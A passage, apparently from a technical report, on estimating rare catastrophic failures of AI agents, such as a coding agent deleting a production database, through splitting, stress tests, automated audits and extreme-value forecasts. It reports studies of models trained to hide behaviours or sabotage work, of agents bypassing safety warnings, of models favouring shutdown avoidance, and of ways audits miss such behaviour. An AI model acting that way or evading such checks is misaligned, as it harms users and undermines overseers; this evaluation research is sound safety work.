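| Layer 4 representations, then score | 1.29 | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final-layer representations, then score | 1.25 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3 representations, then score | 1.19 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Score only | 1.86 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random groups | 2.14 | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The best version of splitting needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, a far smaller saving than the 3,000-fold one in the ideal example. With the score alone, splitting needed more samples than direct sampling.

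The best version found failures reliably, whereas direct sampling with 14,336 stories would find none 84% of the time. But the spread of the best version's estimates, 2.0 in 100,000, was larger than the probability itself, so a single estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. The reference value is also rough, with a standard error of 28%, because it rests on only 13 toxic stories among about a million.

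Liu and colleagues also used Weighted Ensemble to estimate how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests. For three requests with compliance rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, the average estimates were within 14%, 16% and 26% of the direct counts. Failures this common hardly need a special method. With the same number of answers (1,024), direct sampling would have standard errors of 0.50 and 0.60 percentage points on the first two requests, while the Weighted Ensemble estimates varied by 0.52 and 0.76 points over five repeats. The Weighted Ensemble estimates had a clearly smaller spread than direct sampling only on the rarest request.

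A more distinctive advantage is that the samples remain useful if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, failures became 6.6 times as common. When the method had used internal representations, estimates from the old samples stayed within 2.1% of the direct count, whereas two methods that had learned a proposal distribution for the original definition gave estimates about 60% too low. A developer who decides after the test that deleting a backup also counts as a failure could regrade the saved runs, although the groups may suit the new failure less well.

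### Rewriting one text many times

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also restarts generation from partial texts, but it revises one text repeatedly instead of keeping a population. At each step, the method cuts the text at a random point and the model writes a new ending. The new text replaces the old one if it scores higher. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability that falls as the drop in score grows. The preference for high scores gets stronger over ten stages of 40,000 steps each, and a statistical correction then recovers the probabilities under the original model.

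They tested this on TinyStories-8M by measuring how often its stories were unusually hard to read. Splitting could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could, with both methods using about 400 million tokens. Many of the most extreme texts consisted of repeated syllables rather than sophisticated prose, and one had a character named "Trurururu".

Dorman and colleagues also compared the full results with those from half as many steps. Some estimates for the rarest events differed by almost as much as the estimates themselves, so the researchers considered only the order of magnitude of these estimates reliable.

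Yang and colleagues then tried the method on the events from their own tests, in which a certain word appears in a text. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small local changes, which make it hard to reach texts unlike the current one. They gave it 1.38 times the computing budget of their own importance-sampling method, and it might have found some examples with a much larger budget. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using the method for one-in-a-million events, especially since the presence of a word, unlike a readability score, doesn't change gradually.

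### Searching over inputs

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering related to splitting, can search for rare inputs. It keeps the inputs with the highest scores, makes small random changes to copies of them, and accepts a change only if the score stays above the current threshold. The random changes follow the original input distribution, so the product of the level probabilities still estimates *p*.

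Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use splitting in a method called RareTrap, which needs only a model's responses. RareTrap draws a short list of random numbers and converts it into a prompt using the word representations of a separate model. Changing the numbers slightly produces new prompts. The failures were very long or highly repetitive responses, so the progress score was the length or repetitiveness of a response.

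Eshra and colleagues found such behaviour in ten open-weight models and in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with only 200 evaluations. They caution that the probabilities describe their artificial prompt distribution, not how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. A tester could vary the repository size or the wording of the request for the coding agent in the same way, but would have to define a realistic distribution for them.

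In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) address failures that don't come with a score. Their method converts each input into a vector and measures how close it is to the vectors of known failures. They calculate that subset simulation needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a probability of one in 100,000, compared with 10 million for direct sampling at 10% error.

SCARCE was tested on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to act against its safety training, in a simulated population of ordinary users and attackers. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, its average error against the reference values was 2.6%. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the test can't confirm that the true error is that small.

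Being close to known failures is not the same as failing, so SCARCE corrects the result with labelled examples:

$$P(\text{failure})=P(\text{high score})\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of high-scoring cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that score highly. If half of the agent's deletions happen in a way that the labelled examples don't include and that gets low scores, the measured recall will be twice the true recall, and the estimated rate will be half the true rate.

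SCARCE also has a "high-probability upper envelope", which is easy to mistake for an upper bound on the failure rate. It limits how far the *estimate* can exceed the true probability. Let $\hat P_l$ be the running product after level *l* and $P_l$ the true probability of getting that far. If the estimate at each level is not too high on average, Ville's inequality gives

$$\Pr\left(\hat P_l \ge \frac{P_l}{\delta}\ \text{at any level } l\right)\le\delta$$

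With δ = 5%, the estimate reaches 20 times the true failure rate in at most 5% of tests, even if the tester stops early. An estimate of 20 in a million therefore supports a lower bound of one in a million on the failure rate. An estimate of zero supports no upper bound, because the guarantee limits only how far the estimate can exceed the true rate.

Estimates of zero also make it hard to compare methods. Squared error barely penalises them, while measures based on logarithms make them infinitely bad. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that avoids both problems. If *p* is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, the loss is

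$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With α = 0, which gives squared error, an estimate ten times too high has 100 times the loss of one ten times too low. With α = 1.5 and a negligible ε, the two losses are equal. With α = 2, the estimate that is too low has about 4.8 times the loss of the one that is too high. For catastrophic actions, an α above 1.5 is reasonable, since underestimating the risk can lead a developer to release a dangerous agent.

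Parulekar and Liu used this loss to evaluate their own splitting method on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random inputs make a particular word the model's most likely next word. These probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method changes the activations just before the model's final step instead of changing the text. It rarely gives an estimate of zero, but it relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and errors in that fit carry over to the estimate.

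When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the paper's method beat the best existing one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The existing method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily.

### Saving and restarting an agent

A tester can continue a text with only the text so far, but continuing an agent's episode also requires the environment exactly as the agent left it. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* calls for a checkpoint with all the simulator state needed for a restart. For the coding agent, this includes the conversation history, the files, the database contents and any running processes. Running the agent in a virtual machine lets the tester save most of this in one snapshot. Each copy needs its own machine and database, or its changes will affect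 the other copies. Each copy also needs fresh random numbers, or all ten may do the same thing.

Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo what the agent has done outside the machine. If the agent sends an email and the tester restores an earlier state, the recipient still has the email. The PocketOS deletion took a single call to an outside cloud provider, so a tester who wanted to split such episodes would have to replace the provider with a simulated service and save its state too. The simulated service has to behave realistically even in unusual situations, because most of the runs in splitting take place there.

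Restarting late in an episode saves money, but the cost falls by less than the number of calls does, because the model still has to process the earlier history. In the earlier cost example, an episode of 50 model calls cost $1.61 in tokens with Claude Opus 5.5. A copy restarted after the 40th call would make 20% of the calls for about 24% of the price, or $0.39, assuming the provider still has the history in its cache.

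The progress score may be the hardest part. The ideal score for a partial episode is the probability that it ends in failure. Yang and colleagues point out that before the agent has done anything, this score is *p*, so computing it would solve the original problem. They give data deletion as an example of a failure that is easy to define but has no natural measure of progress. Training a model to predict deletions is also difficult, because ordinary testing produces only about one deletion per 1/*p* episodes. A tester could instead use a checklist of warning signs or ask another model to rate each partial episode.

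### Deletions with and without warning signs

Suppose the coding agent deletes the database in one episode in a million, and always through the following steps.

| What the agent has done | Chance, given the previous step | Share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Found the production password | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| Connected to the production database | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Decided to rebuild a faulty table | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
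| Written a script that drops the table | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Looked for a way around a safety warning | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Run the script | 10% | 1 in a million |

Splitting works best in a case like this. Each step is easy to detect in the log, and 6,000 partial runs produce about 100 deletions. The developer can also read those runs to see how the deletions happen.

Splitting loses most of its advantage if the final action comes with little warning. Suppose 1% of episodes connect to the production database, and one in 10,000 of those then deletes it in a single step. Splitting at the connection cuts the number of runs needed for a 23% error by a factor of 83, from 18.5 million to about 224,000. The factor can't exceed 100, however the tester divides the runs, because splitting makes connections more common but still only one in 10,000 of them leads to a deletion.

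Even the 83-fold reduction assumes that all the saved states are equally dangerous. The test would produce about 200 connected states and continue each about 1,000 times, so a modest correlation between copies would remove much of the gain. The tester could skip the first step by building a connected state by hand, but would then have to measure separately how often the agent reaches such a state.

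If nothing before the deletion distinguishes a dangerous episode from a safe one, splitting has no advantage. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agent erased records by running an ordinary test suite. An agent about to do this looks like any other agent checking its work, so a score based on suspicious database activity stays at zero until the records are gone. The tester could include running the test suite in the score only if they already knew it was dangerous.

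The error is hardest to notice when an agent has both kinds of failure. Suppose it deletes the database by the six steps in one episode in two million, and through a test suite equally often. As with an importance-sampling proposal that misses a route, the estimate will almost always be about half the true rate, because the chance that any of the 6,000 runs includes a deletion through a test suite is about 0.3%.

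A result with no deletions has the same limitation. Suppose the test gets through five levels and then records no deletions in 1,000 runs at the sixth. If the runs are independent and every deletion must pass through all five earlier levels, this suggests a failure rate below about three in 100 million. But if a deletion can happen without any of the earlier steps, only the first 1,000 runs are a fair sample of how often it does, and they support an upper bound no lower than 0.3%.

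## Stress tests and tests from prepared states

In a stress test, the tester builds a dangerous situation by hand and starts the agent in it, whereas in splitting the agent has to get into the situation by itself. For the coding agent, the situation could be a code freeze, an urgent bug, and a test suite that overwrites a production table, as in the rebuilt Replit incident. The tester can learn how the agent behaves there from a few hundred episodes. To estimate the risk in ordinary use, the tester also has to find out how often the situation arises.

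### Situation times response

Divide all episodes into situations that don't overlap, so that each episode belongs to exactly one. The failure probability is then

$$p=\sum_s P(s)\,P(\text{failure}\mid s)$$

Each term multiplies how often a situation arises by how often the agent fails in it. A term of one in a million might be the product of one in 10,000 and one in 100, and the tester can bound each factor with far fewer than three million episodes.

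Suppose the developer picks 36,887 past episodes at random and finds none in which the test suite could reach the production database. By the same formula as for failure-free episodes, the developer can say with 97.5% confidence that this situation arises in fewer than one episode in 10,000. The developer then builds 368 versions of the situation, and the agent deletes nothing in any of them, so its failure rate there is below one in 100, also with 97.5% confidence. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the developer can multiply them and claim, with 95% confidence, that deletions in this situation happen in fewer than one episode in a million. At the earlier price of $2.11 per episode, the stress tests cost about $780, not counting the work of building them.

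Other ways of dividing the limit work too.

| Limit on the situation's frequency | Logs without it | Limit on the failure rate in it | Clean stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 368 | 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36,887 | 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 368,887 | 1 in 10 | 36 |

Grading logs usually takes less work than running stress tests, because the episodes have already run. But more logs help only if the situation is very rare. If it arises in as many as one episode in 1,000, the developer will find it in the logs and still need thousands of stress tests.

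Multiplying two separate bounds is simple but wasteful when both records are clean. Let *a* be the frequency of the situation and *b* the failure rate in it. With *n*<sub>1</sub> logs and *n*<sub>2</sub> stress tests, both records come out clean with a probability of about e<sup>−(*n*<sub>1</sub>*a* + *n*<sub>2</sub>*b*)</sup>. Among all pairs whose product is exactly *p*<sub>0</sub>, this probability is highest when *n*<sub>1</sub>*a* = *n*<sub>2</sub>*b*. Keeping it at or below 5% even then requires

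$$n_1 n_2\ge\frac{(\ln 20)^2}{4\,p_0}\approx\frac{2.24}{p_0}$$

A limit of one in a million requires only 1,498 logs and 1,498 stress tests, instead of 3,688 of each. The original 36,887 logs and 368 stress tests support a limit of one in six million. The developer has to choose both numbers in advance, and this version of the test fails if the situation appears in even one log.

### What the product assumes

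These bounds cover deletions in only one situation. A claim about all deletions needs a complete list of situations, including a catch-all category for any not named. Episodes in which the test suite can't reach production make up more than 99.99% of the total, so the agent's failure rate in them also has to be below about one in a million. If the 36,887 logs also contain no deletions, the upper bound on that rate is still only about one in 10,000. Lowering it to one in a million by direct testing would require the three million episodes that the stress tests were meant to avoid.

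The developer therefore needs another reason to believe the agent won't delete the database in the remaining episodes, such as account permissions that allow deletions only in the listed situations.

A longer list of situations also needs stricter bounds. With ten situations, a total of one in a million leaves one in ten million for each, and the 5% risk of error must be split across 20 bounds. About 60,000 logs, shared across all ten situations, and 6,000 stress tests per situation would be enough.

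Existing lists of unsafe situations are probably far from complete. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to work through the sequences of tool calls that an environment allows and invent realistic requests that could make each one go wrong. They also turned the unsafe cases in existing safety benchmarks into rules and added these to the agent's instructions. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, the agents still acted unsafely in more than 20% of the new cases, and this share rose as the researchers generated more. Agents can ignore rules, so some of these cases may involve dangers that the rules already covered. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their own list is complete, since the number of possible unsafe situations is unlimited.

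The stress tests also have to be at least as dangerous as the real situation. If customers' versions of the situation lead to deletions ten times as often as the developer's versions, the bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. An exaggerated stress test can't make the bound too low, though a safe agent may fail it. An agent that recognises the test may behave better than it would with a customer. Each of the 368 tests should use a different version of the situation, because reruns of a single version are correlated.

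Finally, the situation has to be as common in use as it was in the logs. If the developer starts selling to small companies that keep test data and customer data in one database, it could become 100 times as common. Defining situations by the task and its environment alone lets the developer reuse logs from older versions of the agent, because whether a test suite can reach production doesn't depend on the model. A new version then needs only 368 new stress tests. If the definition includes something the agent does, such as looking for a password, the developer has to measure the frequency again for every version.

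### Automated search

Developers increasingly use other models to find dangerous situations. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model simulates a scenario, the model under test responds to it, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests harder to recognise. An add-on to the third version runs the tested model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a tool that works out the cause of each failure it has found, writes new executable tests based on that explanation, and groups failures with the same cause.

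A search that rewards only failures can return many versions of the same failure. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares guided search with random testing on five applications. Guided search found substantially more failures. Also rewarding variety produced more kinds of failure in all five applications but fewer failures overall, which makes it the better choice for a developer trying to complete a list of situations.

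Engineers developed a related method, adaptive stress testing, for aircraft. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A simulator puts two aircraft on converging courses, and a search algorithm chooses the pilots' manoeuvres second by second. The algorithm gets a high reward if the aircraft nearly collide, and a lower one the further apart they pass. Each improbable manoeuvre also lowers the reward, so the algorithm searches for the most likely way to a near-collision. This penalty is needed because almost any system fails if enough unlikely things go wrong at once.

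The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first warning. Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases in which only one fails. A developer could use this approach to compare a new version of an agent with the old one. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving, where deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than the original search algorithm did, and found them more efficiently.

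For the coding agent, the search could choose error messages, timeouts and user replies instead of manoeuvres. The developer would need to know roughly how common each is so that the search could rank plausible routes to a deletion above far-fetched ones.

### When the search finds something

A deletion found by search shows that deletions are possible, but not how frequent they are. If a search provokes deletions in 40 of 200 episodes, that 20% rate depends on how well the search works, and a better search could reach 60% with the same agent.

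In the aircraft tests, the search found near-collisions in 18% of encounters. A later prototype had about one near-collision per 5,700 encounters in almost six million ordinary simulations, a rate roughly 1,000 times lower. Lee and colleagues also report a probability density for each near-collision, such as 5.3 × 10<sup>−18</sup>, but these densities are useful only for ranking the routes to a near-collision that the search found. A failure probability would have to add up all the routes, including the ones the search missed.

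Language-model audits have the same limitation. *CART* (2026), which describes a search tool that concentrates on a model's weak points, warns that the share of tests in each category reflects how the tool allocated its search budget, not how common the problem is in the real world. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) calls the absolute scores from its Petri audits "not meaningful" because they depend on an arbitrary and adversarial mix of prompts. Comparing two models' scores is still reasonable if both were tested on the same mix.

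To estimate how often a deletion found by searching would happen in use, the developer has to describe the situation it occurred in, count how often that situation appears in the logs, and run new stress tests of it. The episodes from the search can't be used in the estimate, because the developer picked the situation partly for its bad results, and some of those were bad luck. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, show the same selection effect with a good result. They compared three ways of organising an agent on 80 tasks. The version with planning and checking succeeded 3.75 percentage points more often than the basic one on the first 40 tasks, but had no advantage on the other 40. Forty tasks are too few to rule out a small real advantage, but anyone who looked only at the first 40 would have reported one. They recommend describing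 the situation only by features known before the agent starts, and fixing that description before running any new tests.

### When the search finds nothing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a risk isn't necessarily low because a red team, a group that deliberately looks for weaknesses, failed to find it. An empty search, meaning one that finds no failure, can support a bound only if the tester knows how likely the search was to succeed. Let *d* be the chance that one search finds a deletion when the agent's failure rate is at the limit. Such an agent passes *m* independent searches with probability (1 − *d*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which must be 5% or less. One empty search is enough if *d* is 95%, but no number is enough if *d* is unknown. Kaur adds that the search must also distinguish dangerous agents from safe ones, since a search that provokes failures in every agent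 provides no information.

Researchers can measure *d* by planting failures in models and seeing whether an investigator finds them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made as many as ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, 30.9% with summaries of Petri transcripts, and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another model to write many varied prompts.

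At an average detection rate of 35.5% per run, seven independent runs that find nothing would be enough for 95% confidence. But the rate varied widely between behaviours. The investigator with ordinary chat noticed a model's special concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs and a habit of deferring to users in only 17. The second behaviour would require ten runs that find nothing, and no number is enough for a behaviour that the investigator always misses. Detection also depended on how the model was trained. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but it lost most of its advantage on models that had learned it from examples and then had the tougher training against confessing. A developer looking for an unknown failure doesn't know which of these models the agent resembles.

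Treutlein and colleagues ran a smaller test that was closer to a real audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, added two harmless ones, and ran Petri on each, producing about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions. The automated report identified one of the three saboteurs. The transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging obscured it. A human auditor who read the highest-scoring transcripts as well as the report correctly classified all five models within two hours.

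Catching three out of three gives a 95% lower bound of only 37% on the method's chance of catching such a model. The saboteurs were also easier to find than a one-in-a-million failure would be. They did not try to hide, and even the subtler ones sabotaged some ordinary coding work, although in less than 1% of cases. To support a limit of one in a million, the developer would have to plant failures that are equally rare, for example by training 60 versions of the agent, each to delete the database in response to a different rare trigger. As with the 60 deletions planted for the grader, finding them all would put the miss rate below about 5%, but only for failures of this kind.

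### Raising the danger by a known amount

A stress test can give a frequency directly if the tester knows exactly how much more likely the test makes each danger. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) did this for driving. The researchers left the self-driving car unchanged and altered the traffic around it. Most of the time, the other vehicles behaved as in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them was more likely than a real driver to make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. The researchers knew the probability of each move in both normal and altered traffic, so they could give every crash an importance weight.

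In simulation, the altered traffic raised the crash rate 20,000-fold, from about one in 6.3 million tests to one in 312. Feng and colleagues needed about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million to estimate the original crash rate to within 30%. They then drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic.

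The weights didn't become very uneven over long drives, because the researchers left most moves unaltered. They trained a network to choose which moves to alter, using only the moments when a crash was close and discarding more than 99% of the simulated time steps. One version of this training produced traffic that led to an underestimate of the crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see this because they had run 234 million ordinary simulations for comparison. Running that many with a language-model agent would be very expensive.

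The developer of the coding agent could similarly leave the agent unchanged, measure in the logs how common expired passwords, timeouts and misleading error messages are, and then make them more common in the tests. Anything the developer doesn't vary stays as rare as before. Feng and colleagues varied the other vehicles and the shape of the road but not, for example, the weather, so their estimate doesn't cover crashes in fog.

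In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends combining this correction with automated search. DNV first trains a simple model to predict where a system fails. It then runs tests from both that region and normal conditions, called a defensive mixture, to get an upper bound on the failure rate. In trials on cruise control and a drone, this gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV stresses that the bound holds only if the simulator is realistic and the assumed operating conditions are right.

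### Tasks with several milestones

Some catastrophic actions take several steps. To steal a company's data, an agent might have to find an exposed server, obtain a login, gain administrator rights and copy the files. If it never finds a server in testing, the later steps go untested. Phuong and colleagues (2024) therefore divided dangerous tasks into milestones and started the agent at each one from a prepared state. To test the third step above, for example, the tester would give the agent a working login. Because success is the dangerous outcome, a clean record means that every attempt failed.

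*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata et al.) works out what such a record implies about a long series of attempts in use. In its model, the agent has to pass *k* milestones in order. Each attempt at milestone *i* succeeds with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*. If the attempt succeeds, the agent moves forward one milestone, and if it fails, the agent returns to its last checkpoint. Every attempt uses one unit of a total budget *B*.

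Under full reset there are no checkpoints, so the agent needs *k* successes in a row. Such a run can end at *B* − *k* + 1 different points in the series, and each of these has a probability of at most *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>⋯*p<sub>k</sub>*. Adding them up gives

$$P(\text{completion})\le(B-k+1)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

Under full retention, the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, so its *k* successes can fall anywhere among the *B* attempts:

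$$P(\text{completion})\le\binom{B}{k}\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

The difference can be very large. Suppose a task has four milestones, each with a success rate of one in 1,000 per attempt, and the agent makes 10,000 attempts. Under full reset, its chance of completing the task is about one in 100 million. Under full retention, it is about 99%, because the agent needs about 4,000 attempts on average to pass all four milestones.

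In the earlier example, the tester has ten clean attempts at each of four milestones and doesn't know the success rates. Bounding each rate separately would not work. To keep the total risk of error at 2.5%, each bound would have to be about 40%, and the product of the four, 2.5%, is already above a 1% limit for a single pass through the task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues treat the 40 attempts jointly, as in the calculation for logs and stress tests. The product is then largest when all four rates are 8.8%, which makes it about one in 16,600. Under the formula for full reset, the risk can grow to 166 times that before it reaches 1%, which gives the 169 attempts mentioned earlier.

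With checkpoints at some milestones, the same counting argument gives results in between. The table shows how many attempts the clean record covers for a 1% risk at 97.5% confidence.

| Checkpoints between the four milestones | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| None (full reset) | 169 |
| One | 20 |
| Two | 12 |
| Three (full retention) | 10 |

A single checkpoint removes most of the allowance. The first three figures are slightly conservative because the counting argument overstates the risk. For full reset, a computer-assisted proof raises the number from 169 to 185, and at 186 the risk could exceed 1%.

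For large budgets, the reset rule largely determines whether testing is practical. To bound the risk below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean tests under full reset and 16 million under full retention. They also show that if the agent is almost certain to get through one stretch between checkpoints within its budget, testing that stretch is nearly useless, and the tester should divide the tests equally among the milestones in the harder stretches. Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted setup, still use up attempts. Accounting for this reduced the number of clean tests needed in one six-step example from 78 to 63.

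Testers therefore have to find out what progress an agent loses when an attempt fails. A stolen password keeps working until somebody changes it, and an agent that can write notes to itself may keep what it has learned. A developer who wipes the agent's memory and working environment after each attempt gets closer to a full reset, but can't undo changes the agent has already made on someone else's server.

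### From prepared states to real ones

The four-by-ten record comes from a real evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, who tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a task called "Implement paper". Both models failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the four milestones. Using Bayesian statistics with a uniform prior for each milestone, Phuong and colleagues reported an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. They made no claim about repeated attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record only to illustrate their calculation, and the result depends on an assumption that can't be tested with this record.

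Under the transport assumption, the agent's chance of success from a prepared state is at least as high as its chance from any state it reaches in use. Stress tests must similarly be at least as dangerous as the real situation, but here the condition must hold for every milestone and every possible history. The assumption fails if the agent gets better with practice, or if a prepared state lacks a clue that the agent would have picked up on the way. An earlier study by Højmark and colleagues found that milestone tests can underestimate how often agents complete whole tasks. The model also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or reach its goal by another route.

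A shared cause can break the assumption even if every prepared state is realistic. Suppose one company in 100 uses the same default password everywhere, so every attempt against it succeeds and every attempt against the others fails. If the tester picks a new company for each test, the success rate is 1% at every milestone. Under full retention, the model then gives a one-in-10,000 chance of completing a two-milestone task in two attempts. The true chance is one in 100, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

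If attempts can depend on each other in any way, multiplying the milestones' success rates does not tighten the bound. The 40 clean tests then bound the chance of completing the task in one pass at about 9%, as 40 clean runs of the whole task would, rather than at one in 16,600. Any bound below 9% relies on the transport assumption.

A developer can save states that the agent reaches by itself, as in splitting, and check whether it succeeds as often from them as from prepared states. This works for the early milestones if the agent sometimes passes them. If the agent never gets past the first milestone, it produces no later states to compare.

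## Predicting failure rates beyond the size of the test

An agent that never deletes a database in testing may still be more likely to do so on some tasks than on others. If the developer can measure these small probabilities, their pattern may show how the risk grows with the number of tasks. Several methods extend this pattern to forecast failure rates far too low to observe. These forecasts require far fewer tests than an upper bound does, but they are much easier to get wrong.

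### The riskiest task in a thousand and in a million

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the elicitation probability *q*(*x*), which is the probability that the agent fails on a fixed task *x*. A single run shows only whether the agent failed, but *q*(*x*) can differ enormously between tasks on which no run failed.

Let *Q*(*n*) be the value that *q*(*x*) reaches or exceeds on one task in *n*. It indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of *n* tasks will be. To extrapolate it, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score,

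$$\psi = -\log(-\log q)$$

which rises with *q* and can take any value, so no extrapolated score ever corresponds to a probability above 1. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict floods larger than any on record. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel pattern, each further step up in score reduces the share of tasks above it by the same factor. If *S*(ψ) is the share of tasks with scores above ψ, then for high scores

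$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

with a negative slope *a*. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one task in *n* will exceed, −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. Undoing the two logarithms turns the line into a power law, in which −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent measures *q*(*x*) on 1,000 tasks. One task in 100 has a deletion probability of at least 10<sup>−8</sup>, and one in 1,000 has at least 10<sup>−6</sup>. The exponent has gone from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in tasks multiplies it by 0.75. (Two points are enough for an illustration, though a real fit would use ten.)

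| Number of tasks | Exponent | Deletion probability on the riskiest task |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million, measured |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in a million, measured |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000, forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400, forecast |
| 1 million | 2.5 | 1 in 340, forecast |

Averaging over the whole fitted curve gives an overall failure probability *p* of about one in 33 million. Bounding the rate that tightly by direct sampling would take 100 million episodes without a failure. But about 96% of the forecast risk comes from tasks rarer than one in 1,000, where the developer has almost no data. The forecast is also sensitive to small measurement errors. If the second probability had been 2.5 times lower, the forecast for *p* would be one in 150 million, and if it had been 2.5 times higher, one in 9 million.

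Measuring probabilities as small as 10<sup>−8</sup> is itself difficult. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. An agent can delete a database in many ways over many steps, so the developer would need importance sampling or splitting to estimate the probability on every task. Angell and colleagues combined importance-sampling estimates with an extreme-value forecast for harmful answers to reworded requests.

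### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers fitted the line using between 100 and 1,000 of these requests, then predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and for the versions of those models before safety training.

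The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecast was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time and had larger errors.

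Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful output when the model answers each of *n* requests once. This forecast is the closest to what a developer needs to know about an agent in use. When they fitted the line to 1,000 requests, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of 20.

In a test closer to how agents behave, the researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or health advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to gain power or avoid being shut down. From samples in which no prompt made the model favour that option, they forecast the share of prompts that would. The forecasts were off by about one order of magnitude on average, compared with four for the simpler method. However, a model that chooses such an option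 in a quiz might not take the action when given real tools.

All these forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger extrapolations, since billions of queries need only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. The distance on the plot is only slightly longer, but the new queries can include kinds that the small test was very unlikely to contain. When Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two attack models, the forecasts overestimated by more the further they extrapolated. The method doesn't provide uncertainty estimates.

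### Why the forecast is usually too high, and when it is too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, split the error of this method into parts. For a test of *M* tasks and a deployment of *N*, the predicted highest score minus the actual one is

$$T + C - G + \text{remainder}$$

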